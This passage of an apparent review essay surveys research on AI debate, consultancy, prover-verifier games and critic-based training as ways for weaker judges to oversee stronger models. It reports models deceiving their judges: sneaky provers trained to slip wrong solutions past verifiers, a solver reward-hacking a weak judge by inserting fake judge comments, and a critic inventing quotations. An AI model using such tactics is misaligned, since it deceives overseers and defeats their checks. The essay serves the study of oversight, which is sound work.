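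In the original proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Most experiments instead assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, so that a wrong answer is always defended. If the honest debater usually wins, honesty is the better strategy for winning debates.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a comparison called consultancy to find out what the opponent adds. A single expert argues for an answer, which is correct half the time, and the judge asks questions before choosing between the two possible answers. Michael and colleagues meant this to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which a person rates the output of an expert they can't trust. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position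 as the judge.

### Hidden stories and verified quotes

The best-known test is in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which used questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, the reading test that Wen and colleagues also used. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the strongest models, debated the answers with access to the whole story. The judges saw only the question, two possible answers and the debate. General knowledge was little help because the stories were fiction.

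Each debate had three rounds. In each round, both debaters wrote up to 150 words without seeing what the other was writing. A consultant wrote up to 300 words per round, so that judges read the same amount either way. To make the arguments more persuasive, the researchers had the model write 16 versions of each one, and another model picked the version most likely to convince a judge. A program marked quotations that exactly matched the story as verified, and judges knew to trust only those.

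Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people and kept 21, based on how well they explained their decisions and how often they agreed with one another. They also used GPT-4-Turbo as a judge.

| What the judge saw | People | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The 60% comes from a separate set of 24 questions, so it is only a rough baseline. The comparison between debate and consultancy is firmer, because the same people judged the same 47 questions both ways. In the research that produced the questions, people who had read the stories got 89% right on a somewhat harder set. A debate of at most 900 words therefore helped the judges nearly as much as reading a story several times as long.

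Judges' confidence also helped predict their accuracy. Of the judgments made with at least 75% confidence, about two thirds of the total, 94% were right. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy, which surprised the researchers, since questions let judges steer the debate towards whatever they are unsure about.

Khan and colleagues read through every case in which a person chose the wrong answer. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge did not get the key evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. These consultants quoted passages that seemed to support them and avoided the ones that didn't, so the judge could not tell them apart from honest consultants who had no contrary evidence to show. In 67% of the failed debates, the debater with the right answer chose its quotes badly, which a better debater might avoid.

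### Why an opponent might reverse the effect of persuasion

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AIs were, using AI judges instead of people. More persuasive debaters made these judges more accurate, and more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

A consultant argues for the right answer half the time, so greater persuasiveness makes judges more accurate only if it raises their acceptance of right answers more than their acceptance of wrong ones. Judges already accept most of the right answers, so their acceptance of wrong ones has more room to rise. If a consultant always persuaded the judge, the judge would be right half the time. The consultant makes judges more willing to accept an answer without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

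A debate judge can't accept both answers, so a general readiness to be convinced doesn't favor either debater. Khan and colleagues gave each debater ratings like those of chess players, one for when it defended right answers and another for when it defended wrong ones. When two copies of a model debate,

accuracy in debate = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating when wrong − rating when right) / 400))

If a model's rating is 100 points higher when it argues for the correct answer than when it argues for a wrong one, the judge will be right 64% of the time. With a gap of 200 points, that rises to 76%. Extra skill that raises both ratings equally doesn't change the judge's accuracy. Accuracy improves only if skill raises the rating for correct answers more, as it did in a tournament between 20 versions of four models, where the more persuasive ones had wider gaps.

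When debate helps a person find the truth, the likely reason is that the evidence favors the debater with the right answer, who can, if skilled, find the passage that settles the question. Even a skilled debater defending the wrong answer can only find the passages that damage its case least, and its opponent can quote the rest.

A less encouraging explanation is that the models may simply have been bad liars. Developers had trained them to be honest, and Khan and colleagues noticed that they often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Michael and colleagues found signs of the same weakness in GPT-4. When it worked as a consultant, people chose the right answer 87% of the time if it defended the wrong one and only 74% if it defended the right one, perhaps because its lies were easy to spot. Human consultants who defended wrong answers deceived their judges 40% of the time. If truth's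 advantage comes partly from models being bad at lying, it might not hold with a model that has a real interest in deceiving the judge.

The evidence on persuasiveness with human judges is also thin. Khan and colleagues had people judge debates by two weaker models, and accuracy was lower than when GPT-4-Turbo debated. But results for the two weaker models were very similar, even though AI judges rated them 139 points apart, so people and models don't seem to find the same things persuasive.

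### How much do the quotes contribute?

Quotes probably account for much of the effect. Khan and colleagues tested an AI judge that saw only the arguments, only the quotes, or both. It was least accurate with the arguments alone and most accurate with the quotes alone, so the debaters' own words helped the wrong side more than the right one. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotes. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verification, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was true.

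The 2018 proposal had already required that debaters be unable to fake the evidence they reveal. Its one experiment used no words. The judge was a program that recognized handwritten digits from six pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, it was right 88.9% of the time. The liar had to name a false digit at the start and stick to it, and without that rule accuracy was 74.4%.

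It is also unclear whether the debaters need to respond to each other. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), some judges read two one-sided cases, one for each answer, written by consultants who had no opponent.

| What the judge read | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Two consultants, one for each answer | 82.2% | 62.0% |
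| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Hearing a case for each answer accounted for nearly all of the gain on the easier questions and more than half of it on the harder ones. Judges were no more accurate after two rounds of debate than after one, and Khan and colleagues' AI judges did best after one or two rounds. This fits Palod and colleagues' results, in which people seemed to benefit from a two-sided explanation written by a single model. The judges in these experiments seem to have simply compared the evidence on each side, whereas Irving and colleagues expected a debate to work by narrowing the dispute step by step until the judge could settle it.

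### Earlier results with people

The first experiments with human judges found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a text wrote convincing arguments for a right and a wrong answer, and people who had not read all of it tried to pick the right one. The arguments didn't make them more accurate. The researchers then added a round of counterarguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), and people again did about equally well with and without the arguments.

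A year later, Michael and colleagues did find a benefit. Nineteen people, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Only the debaters could read the story, and the judge could continue the exchange for as long as it seemed worthwhile. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The debates were also about a third shorter and revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. They averaged 2.7 rounds, so length is unlikely to explain why they worked when the two-round debates of 2022 had not.

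Whether debate helps may depend on the debaters' skill. When GPT-4 replaced humans as debater and consultant, people were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 quoted the stories less than half as much as the human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates had already appeared in the same debate. Judges also rated it worse at answering its opponent. Khan and colleagues got a better result a few months later with a newer model that could choose among 16 drafts.

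The 10-point advantage with human debaters is barely statistically significant. Michael and colleagues also added the consultancies partway through the project, so the participants differed somewhat between the two conditions.

They also scored the judges on how much probability they gave to the right answer:

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

A judge who stops at once and says 50–50 scores −1. The average score was −0.89 for human debates and −1.24 for human consultancies, so the judges of consultancies would have done better by answering 50–50 at the start. They chose correctly three times out of four, but they were sometimes very confident when they were wrong, and a judge who gives the right answer a probability of only 5% loses 4.3 points.

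### People who already have an opinion

People often already have a view on the questions they ask an AI, unlike questions about a science-fiction story they haven't read. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, talked with either one GPT-4o consultant or two GPT-4o debaters, and then judged the claims again. The AIs had scientific sources to cite.

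Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, with gains of about seven points in both groups. Consultancy left it almost unchanged, at 60.0% compared with 61.4% before. That average hides a large shift in what people believed. Combining the published results for right and wrong consultants gives the following:

| | Agreed with a consultant who was right | Agreed with a consultant who was wrong | d′ | c |
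|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 62% | 39% | 0.58 | −0.01 |
| After the conversation | 84% | 63% | 0.67 | −0.66 |

The consultants won over about as many people to false positions as to true ones. They were persuasive and barely informative.

People with mainstream views were much more accurate after debate than after consultancy (71.1% against 56.0%). Skeptics were only slightly more accurate after debate (69.0% against 64.3%), and that difference could be due to chance. Consultancy made the mainstream group less accurate and the skeptics more accurate, which is hard to explain and may be partly due to chance, as each group had only 34 people. People with mainstream views switched from a right judgment to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies.

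Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a larger experiment with 507 people, who each took part in only one session. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, and arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about their subject. For instance, a participant might believe that supersonic aircraft never existed, and then have to decide whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements. The researchers hid no text from the participants judging the debate and gave them no verified quotes.

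Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The rise after debate is statistically significant, but judging by the published percentages, that group had only about 92 people, too few for 57.6% to be reliably better than guessing. The group had also started well below 50%, perhaps by bad luck, in which case some of its rise would have happened anyway. Another group read a debate and then answered a different question on the same subject. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this gain could be due to chance.

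Pooling several people's judgments helped more. Carro and colleagues combined the answers of people who had seen the same debate, weighting each vote by the voter's confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, and simple majority voting did nearly as well (43.1% to 62.5%). These figures come from a re-analysis of existing answers and count groups instead of people, so they aren't directly comparable with the 57.6%. But Khan and colleagues also found that pooling helped, with several judges together answering 95% to 98% of their questions correctly. Talking a debate over in small groups did not help, as people were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

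### AI judges

AI judges gained much less in the same experiment. They already answered most of the questions correctly, probably because the facts were in their training data. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0% (a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance), and hardly affected three other commercial models. Gemma 3-4B, a small open-weight model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

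When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the subject, its accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it, so the debate seems only to have entrenched the belief. The researchers also told these judges to change their minds if given strong enough reasons, so the judges may have been trying to follow both instructions rather than revising a belief.

Using several AI judges together could make things worse. In panels of three copies of the same model, a judge that disagreed with the majority gave up its answer 25.8% of the time when it was right and 17.7% of the time when it was wrong. Only panels of different models reversed this pattern.

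Carro and colleagues connect these results with an earlier study by Kenton and colleagues (2024), in which weaker models judged debates between stronger ones. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was little better than asking the judge directly, and it could reduce accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Debate may therefore work best when the debaters have a moderate advantage over the judge.

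It is odd, then, that people gained from debate in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, since they were presumably further behind the debaters than any of the commercial models. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most by supplying information the judge lacks, and people lacked more of it than the models did. That would also explain why AI judges benefited so much from Khan and colleagues' debates, where the judges couldn't know the story.

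### Winning by style

A debater can also win for reasons other than the evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one debate about a detective story and decide which of two suspects was guilty. In most debates, one side had rewritten its arguments to exploit a known weakness in human judgment, such as the tendency to be impressed by how an argument sounds or how long it is. That side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent person.

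These tactics moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average. If people would otherwise have split evenly, about 59% would have chosen a side when it used the tactics and about 41% when its opponent did. The effect was similar for all four kinds of tactic, between 7 and 11 points, but the study was too small to confirm the effect of any one kind.

Wording alone may not account for the whole shift, because two of the four tactics also changed the order of the material or added another supporting reason. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the 8.6 points reflect tactics selected for their effectiveness rather than ordinary rhetoric. Only one side used these tactics. If two copies of the same model were both trying to win, both would presumably learn them, and some of the advantage would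 cancel out.

People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to speaking order, but there were only four stories and the order was fixed within each, so two of them may simply have been harder. Either way, the average is close to 50%, which is a poor result for debates in which both sides worked from the same facts and were told not to invent any.

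Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. The 88 people who correctly identified which side was using the tactics chose that side 48% of the time, while everyone else chose it 63% of the time. Nobody assigned people to look at evidence or watch for tactics, so those who were already better judges may have been more likely to do both.

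### What a two-answer quiz leaves out

Despite their differences, the experiments with human judges agree fairly well on how debate compares with consultancy.

| Experiment | Debaters | Consultancy | Debate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% | 84% | +10 |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% | −2 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 78% | 88% | +10 |
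| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 60% | 70% | +10 |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 58% | +9 |

Debate is about ten points ahead in four of the five rows, but judges' accuracy with debate ranges from 58% to 88%. The subject and the available evidence seem to affect a judge's accuracy more than the format does.

The size of the advantage also depends on the rule that consultants are wrong half the time. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human consultants deceived their judges in 40% of the cases where they defended a wrong answer. For overall accuracy to be 74%, judges must have believed them in about 88% of the cases where they were right. Suppose that judges reacted the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time. They would then be right in

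0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 60% ≈ 85%

of cases, about the same as with debate. A person who accepted everything this AI said would do better still, at 90%. What debate offers is protection against wrong answers, of which 16% won their debates while 40% got past the judge of a consultancy. That protection is worth most where mistakes are costly or where the AI is often wrong.

A quiz also guarantees that one of the two answers is right. On an open question both debaters may be wrong, and a judge who has to pick a winner will then endorse a false answer. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who admitted that a question was too hard and could show why, but debaters in these experiments did not have that option.

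In these experiments, the researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend, so even the debater with the correct answer was writing a rationalization. A judge could therefore pick the correct answer every time without learning how an AI reached its answer.

The hardest question is whether judges who lack information can stand in for judges who lack ability. Irving and colleagues proposed this substitution because in 2018 no AI could out-reason people on most subjects, so they suggested giving the debaters more information than the judge. But a judge who hasn't read a story could still understand it, and a single quoted sentence may settle the question. In a difficult proof or a medical forecast, the judge may see all the evidence and still not know what follows from it. Carro and colleagues came closer to this situation by hiding nothing from their judges, who were right much less often,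 but they asked about unfamiliar facts, not difficult reasoning.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Engels and colleagues compared several ways for a weaker AI to oversee a stronger one. For a given difference in strength, debate succeeded most often, but every method succeeded less often as the difference grew. If an argument is long enough, even an honest and equally capable opponent may be unable to find the faulty step.

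## Can an AI be trained to write explanations that people can check?

An AI can be trained to write checkable explanations for easy problems whose answers the trainers already know. OpenAI researchers trained a model to solve more grade-school math problems while keeping its solutions as easy for people to check as before. When they rewarded the model only for right answers, it solved even more problems, but its solutions became much harder for people to check. Newer methods that work without known answers have improved accuracy, but their developers haven't tested whether people find the explanations easier to check.

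### Completeness and soundness

A checkable explanation lets a weaker judge accept right answers and reject wrong ones, even when someone tries to mislead it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, define checkability by two conditions. Completeness holds if the model always solves the problem correctly and the judge accepts its solution. Soundness holds if the judge rejects every wrong solution, even from a model of the same kind that is trying to get a wrong answer accepted.

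Soundness is a stricter standard than the discriminability (d′) that most experiments on explanations measure. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of a model's correct solutions and 5% of the wrong ones the model writes by mistake. The judge's d′ is then about 3.3. If the model can also write deliberately misleading solutions that the judge accepts 60% of the time, d′ against those is about 1.4.

No real judge satisfies either condition perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues settle for one that accepts most correct solutions and is hard to fool with a limited set of attacks. Neither condition requires an explanation to show how the model found its answer, so a checkable explanation can still be unfaithful. They accept this because they think being correct matters more than being understood when the stakes are high.

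### One round of the game

Kirchner and colleagues used a prover-verifier game, which Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, stands in for a person and scores them. Both came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and the prover's initial training used roughly a thousand times as much computation as the verifier's. A program compared each final answer with the known one.

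Each round starts by training the verifier to score correct solutions higher than incorrect ones. It trains on an equal mix of the two, drawn from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. Developers train reward models for RLHF in much the same way, but with labels that come from people's opinions instead of known answers.

Next comes the prover, which the researchers instruct at random to be either helpful or sneaky. The helpful prover has to solve the problem and convince the verifier. The sneaky prover has to convince the verifier of a wrong answer. The prover writes several solutions to each problem, and its reward for each depends on how the verifier's score compares with the average for that batch. These are the rewards when a score is 0.8 above or below average:

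| Solution | Score compared with average | Helpful prover's reward | Sneaky prover's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and convincing | +0.8 | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Wrong but convincing | +0.8 | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| Right but unconvincing | −0.8 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −0.8 | −1 | −1 |

A helpful prover gets the same penalty for a correct solution that the verifier can't follow as for an unconvincing wrong answer. This probably explains some of the method's loss in accuracy.

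The round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's right ones. The researchers then add the new solutions to the mixture and train a fresh verifier on it, so the same trick is less likely to work again. They also reset the prover to its starting point, and it has to find another trick.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) shows how the sneaky prover's tricks changed between training rounds on one word problem. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly found that Shawna is 9 but then multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. In the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. All the arithmetic in that solution is correct, so a reader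 will find the mistake only by comparing the solution with the question.

The details of the reward matter. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correct answers from the helpful prover and incorrect answers from the sneaky prover first, and convincingness second. With this reward, the verifiers didn't steadily become harder to fool. The researchers suspect that the two provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifiers could tell them apart by style without learning to find mistakes.

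They also proved that, if provers could write any solution, the game would have the right kind of stable outcome exactly when perfect completeness and soundness were achievable. In that outcome, the verifier chooses its strategy knowing that the provers will respond as well as they can, and no player gains by changing strategy. Real models can't write every possible solution, and training isn't guaranteed to reach such an outcome.

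### What happened to the solutions

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same prover solely to answer correctly. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible.

They then had 75 people judge solutions from different stages of training, which produced 15,983 judgments after they excluded four people who did no better than chance. Each person had 45 seconds per solution, without a calculator or scratch paper, and didn't learn whether they had been right. People made nearly twice as many mistakes when judging solutions from the prover trained only for right answers as when judging the original model's. The increase was greatest on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where a user would most need to check its work. Wen and colleagues had a related result in their control experiment,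 where rewarding only the answer left the arguments unconvincing.

In the prover-verifier game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly as the rounds went on. By the end, they did as well as they had with the original model, which had learned from math solutions written by people. The game therefore let the model improve at math while keeping its solutions as easy to check as they were at the start.

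Training with the prover-verifier game raised the model's accuracy about half as much as training only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall the legibility tax.

The evidence about the sneaky prover is weaker. People became less accurate at judging its solutions over the rounds, as one would expect if tricks that fool a small model also fool people. But this result comes from a pilot study with ten people, who saw the rounds in order over about a month. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that practice or fatigue affected the results. Practice should have made people more accurate, but fatigue could explain the decline.

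The verifier also has to be the right size. Training went similarly when the prover had about 60 to 1,000 times the verifier's computation. With a verifier ten times smaller still, training became unstable, and in one sample the model answered the question about the age of Shawna's father with "$385". When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become harder to fool. The researchers suggest this is because a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a model like itself.

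Nobody knows where a person would fall on that scale. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that solutions a small model could check were also easier for people to check. They tested this only on grade-school math, where the solutions are all rather similar.

### Separating the solver from the explainer

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve the problem and another could make its rough work readable. Kim and Lee (2026) tried this with small models in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained a solver only to get right answers, then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrote the solver's solutions and played the helpful and sneaky roles against a verifier.

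On 1,024 grade-school math problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator's versions 56.9%. Kim and Lee's own version of the ordinary game reached only 22.3%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the ordinary prover had to write a polished solution without working on the problem first, while the translator started from the solver's work. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may be a main cause of the difference, along with the legibility tax. They also report that the tax was much smaller in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, at about 60% accuracy against 80%.

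They also didn't test the translations on people. They observed that the translations generally became shorter and better organized, but shorter translations aren't always easier to check. In one example, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. The solver correctly added 42 and 126 to get 168. After eight rounds, the translator's version calculated 126, left out the addition and gave 168 as the answer. The sneaky translator's version had the same steps but answered 126. Anyone who checked only whether the answer followed from the last step would prefer the sneaky translator's wrong solution.

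### What "faithful" means here

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, and 99.8% of the translations passed this test. But a matching answer doesn't make the explanation faithful to the solver's reasoning. The instructions told the translator to use that reasoning, but the reward depended only on the final answer and how convincing the verifier found the solution. A translator could therefore ignore how the solver reached its answer and write a new justification, which would be a rationalization even if every step were valid.

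Their mathematical guarantee has the same limit, because it doesn't require the translator to keep the solver's reasons. They prove that the game's stable outcomes are exactly those in which the translator keeps the solver's answer, the verifier accepts right answers, and no solution can make the verifier accept a wrong one.

As with Claude's account of its sum, this matters little to someone who only wants the right answer and can follow every step, but it matters more to someone who wants to know about the solver. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan because of the applicant's postcode, and a translator justifies the decision by the applicant's income. The applicant might spend a year trying to earn more and be rejected again. In such cases, people need a faithful simplification of the real reasons, and a translator giving the same answer as the solver doesn't show that they have one.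 Even if a translator copied the solver's written reasoning perfectly, that reasoning might leave out what produced the answer.

When the solver is wrong, the translator still has to keep its answer, so it has to argue for a false one. Kim and Lee note in their proof that the supposedly faithful translator then has the same job as the sneaky one, which is to trick the verifier. In practice, they reduced the reward for defending a wrong answer convincingly. But an unconvincing defense still received a penalty of 2, while the way they scaled the scores limited the penalty for a convincing one to about 1.7. The translator therefore had no reason to make the solver's mistakes easy to see.

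### Training against a critic

Debate is another way to train a model, and Irving and colleagues originally proposed it for this purpose. An early attempt, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that judges judged reading questions more accurately after the debaters trained against copies of themselves. Its debaters had to defend assigned answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to solve competition math problems and used the debate only to decide its reward.

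In an experiment at Google DeepMind, a model wrote a solution and then, acting as a critic, wrote a short attack on it. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and voted eight times on whether the answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic got the rest, so six votes for the solver gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge stayed fixed during training, and the rewards did not depend on known answers. The researchers compared this method with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which the judge saw only the solution.

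Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It used authoritative language, declared some problems flawed and inserted fake comments from the judge or a critic. When training was 30% complete, it was inserting such comments about 90% of the time. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

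With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained about as reliable as before for much longer, and the solver became slightly more accurate at its best:

| What decided the solver's reward | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weak judge | 72.6% |
| Weak judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the accuracy lost by using the weak judge instead of known answers. The gain is small, about two points, and the comparison rests on three runs without a critic, four with one, and one with known answers. The researchers think it matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak. Someone training a model on questions without known answers can't tell when accuracy has started to fall, so they wouldn't know when to stop.

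The critic also learned to exploit the judge. The judge favored long arguments, so in early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Limiting the critic to between 50 and 150 words solved this, though that may be too few words to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will lead the players to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

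Even with the limit, the critic objected to ambiguous wording in the problems and wrote in bold type and capital letters. Telling it to be honest and confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because its reward depended on persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it decided, the critic started inventing quotations. Letting the solver reply to the critic helped the weakened judge, and the solver ended up nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no reply.

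In a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say the critic is allowed to lie. They compare it to a defense attorney who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. After training, they discard the critic and keep only the solver's first answer, so they care about the critic only as a way to improve that answer.

This makes sense for improving answers, but it doesn't show whether the solutions became better explanations. Training against a critic gives the solver some reason to write out its steps, and the instructions told it to be easy to follow. But the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, even if the reasoning was flawed, and no people checked the solutions. Kenton and colleagues also tried making the solver write short numbered steps, but its accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than with no critic.

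### When a critique helps

Checkability training and debate both rely on solutions being easier to judge than to produce. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested this on difficult, open-ended math problems by having three models check their own solutions. According to human experts, the models consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. A model that approved every step it had written would be right about exactly the steps it had written correctly, so its two shares would be equal. The models therefore did better than blind approval, but this result alone doesn't show that they could reliably find mistakes.

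A model that is better at checking answers than at producing them can still fail to help as a critic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairs of models, in which a stronger model solved programming problems or visual puzzles and a weaker one judged its answers. A critic could agree or disagree with each answer. Every stronger model was better at checking than at solving, but the critic helped the judge in only three pairs.

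In those three pairs, the judge accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often than when it heard only the solver's defense, and it rejected about as many right answers. The critic in each pair was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself.

In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. In the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, for example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B had checked the answer itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% with one. Someone choosing a judge therefore needs to know how it uses critiques as well as how well it judges without them.

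In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal later attributed the difference to whether the judge is capable enough. The five pairs can't settle which explanation is right, since the three that benefited were also the most capable. In all three, a single critique helped as much as a longer exchange. But the researchers measured only the judges' verdicts and didn't train a model on them, so their results don't show whether longer exchanges would help in training.

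### When nobody knows the right answer

Some of these methods need known answers to work, while others need them only to show that they worked.

| Method | How training uses known answers | Tested on people? |
|---|---|---|
| Prover-verifier game | To teach the verifier and set the provers' rewards | Yes, with 45 seconds per solution |
| Separate translator | To train the solver and verifier, and to tell the sneaky translator which answer to avoid | No |
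| Training against a critic | Not at all; researchers used them to measure accuracy | No |
| Critique for a weak judge | No training; researchers used them to score the verdicts | No |

The only method that researchers have tested on people requires questions with known answers, so it can't be used directly where explanations matter most. Trainers who already know the answer to a question don't need an explanation to judge it. They have to hope that a model trained to write checkable solutions to these questions will also do so for others. Kirchner and colleagues think training on varied subjects might achieve this, but they trained on only one set of math problems and didn't test the idea. Christiano and colleagues' reporter faces the same difficulty.

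Kirchner and colleagues suggest that, without known answers, a verifier could learn from whether a model's answers agree with each other or from how convincing they are. But a model can be consistently wrong, and rewarding convincing answers made wrong answers more persuasive in Zhou's experiments. In the prover-verifier game, the researchers used known answers both to set rewards and to show each new verifier which of the convincing solutions were wrong.

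Training against a critic does not require known answers, which makes it the more promising approach for questions such as whether a research plan is sound. But Kenton and colleagues chose math so that they could measure whether the training worked, and they saw the solver's accuracy collapse because they had the answers. Without answers, a critic that won almost every debate would still look suspicious, but one that misled the judge only occasionally might not. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble telling sound reasoning from persuasive reasoning on subjective questions than in math. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest testing such training with a more capable model in place of known answers, which would help only as far as people could trust that model's verdicts.

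## Can reasoning beyond human ability be simplified faithfully?

A short account of an AI's reasoning can be faithful when the conclusion depends on a few things, or on so many that a handful of errors wouldn't matter. Giving a faithful short account is much harder when one wrong step among thousands would overturn the conclusion, because a reader who samples the steps will probably miss it. In mathematics a computer can now check every step, but people may still not understand why the result is true.

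### What a faithful simplification should do

Scientists often explain things by assuming something they know is false. Physics textbooks, for example, explain how a block slides down a slope by assuming there is no friction. The explanation is a good one even though no such slope exists. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such simplifications "felicitous falsehoods", and argues in her 2017 book *True Enough* that they give people real understanding because they highlight features they share with the real thing.

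Michael Strevens argued in his 2008 book *Depth* that an explanation should contain only the factors that made a difference to the outcome. On his view, a simplification can safely misdescribe everything else, and setting friction to zero signals that its actual value doesn't matter. Angela Potochnik, in her 2017 book *Idealization and the Aims of Science*, stresses that people simplify because the world is complicated and their minds are limited. The best simplification therefore depends on who is asking and what they want to know.

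Ignoring friction is a useful falsehood for a block on a steep slope, but it can mislead on a shallow one. Without friction, the block accelerates at g sin θ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²) and θ is the angle of the slope. With friction, it accelerates at g(sin θ − μ cos θ), where μ measures how strongly the surfaces resist sliding. If μ is 0.02, the simple formula gives 4.90 m/s² on a 30° slope and the full one gives 4.73, a difference of less than 4%. On a 2° slope, the simple formula gives 0.34 m/s² and the full one 0.15. By the simple formula, a resting block would start to slide on a 1° slope, but friction would actually hold it in place.

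These ideas suggest three conditions for a faithful simplification of an AI's reasoning. It should keep whatever makes a difference to the conclusion, let a reader correctly predict what the AI would conclude in other cases within a stated range, and mark what it leaves out. The textbook's account of the block meets all three conditions on steep slopes, and it marks the omission of friction with the word "frictionless".

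Correct predictions alone are not enough, since Claude's story about carrying the 1 predicts its sums but describes the wrong method.

A student who learns a physics formula that ignores friction can add friction back and see how much it matters. Someone who can't follow an AI's reasoning can't check a simplified version of it this way, so they have to trust that the omitted parts make no difference.

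### Reasoning with no short summary

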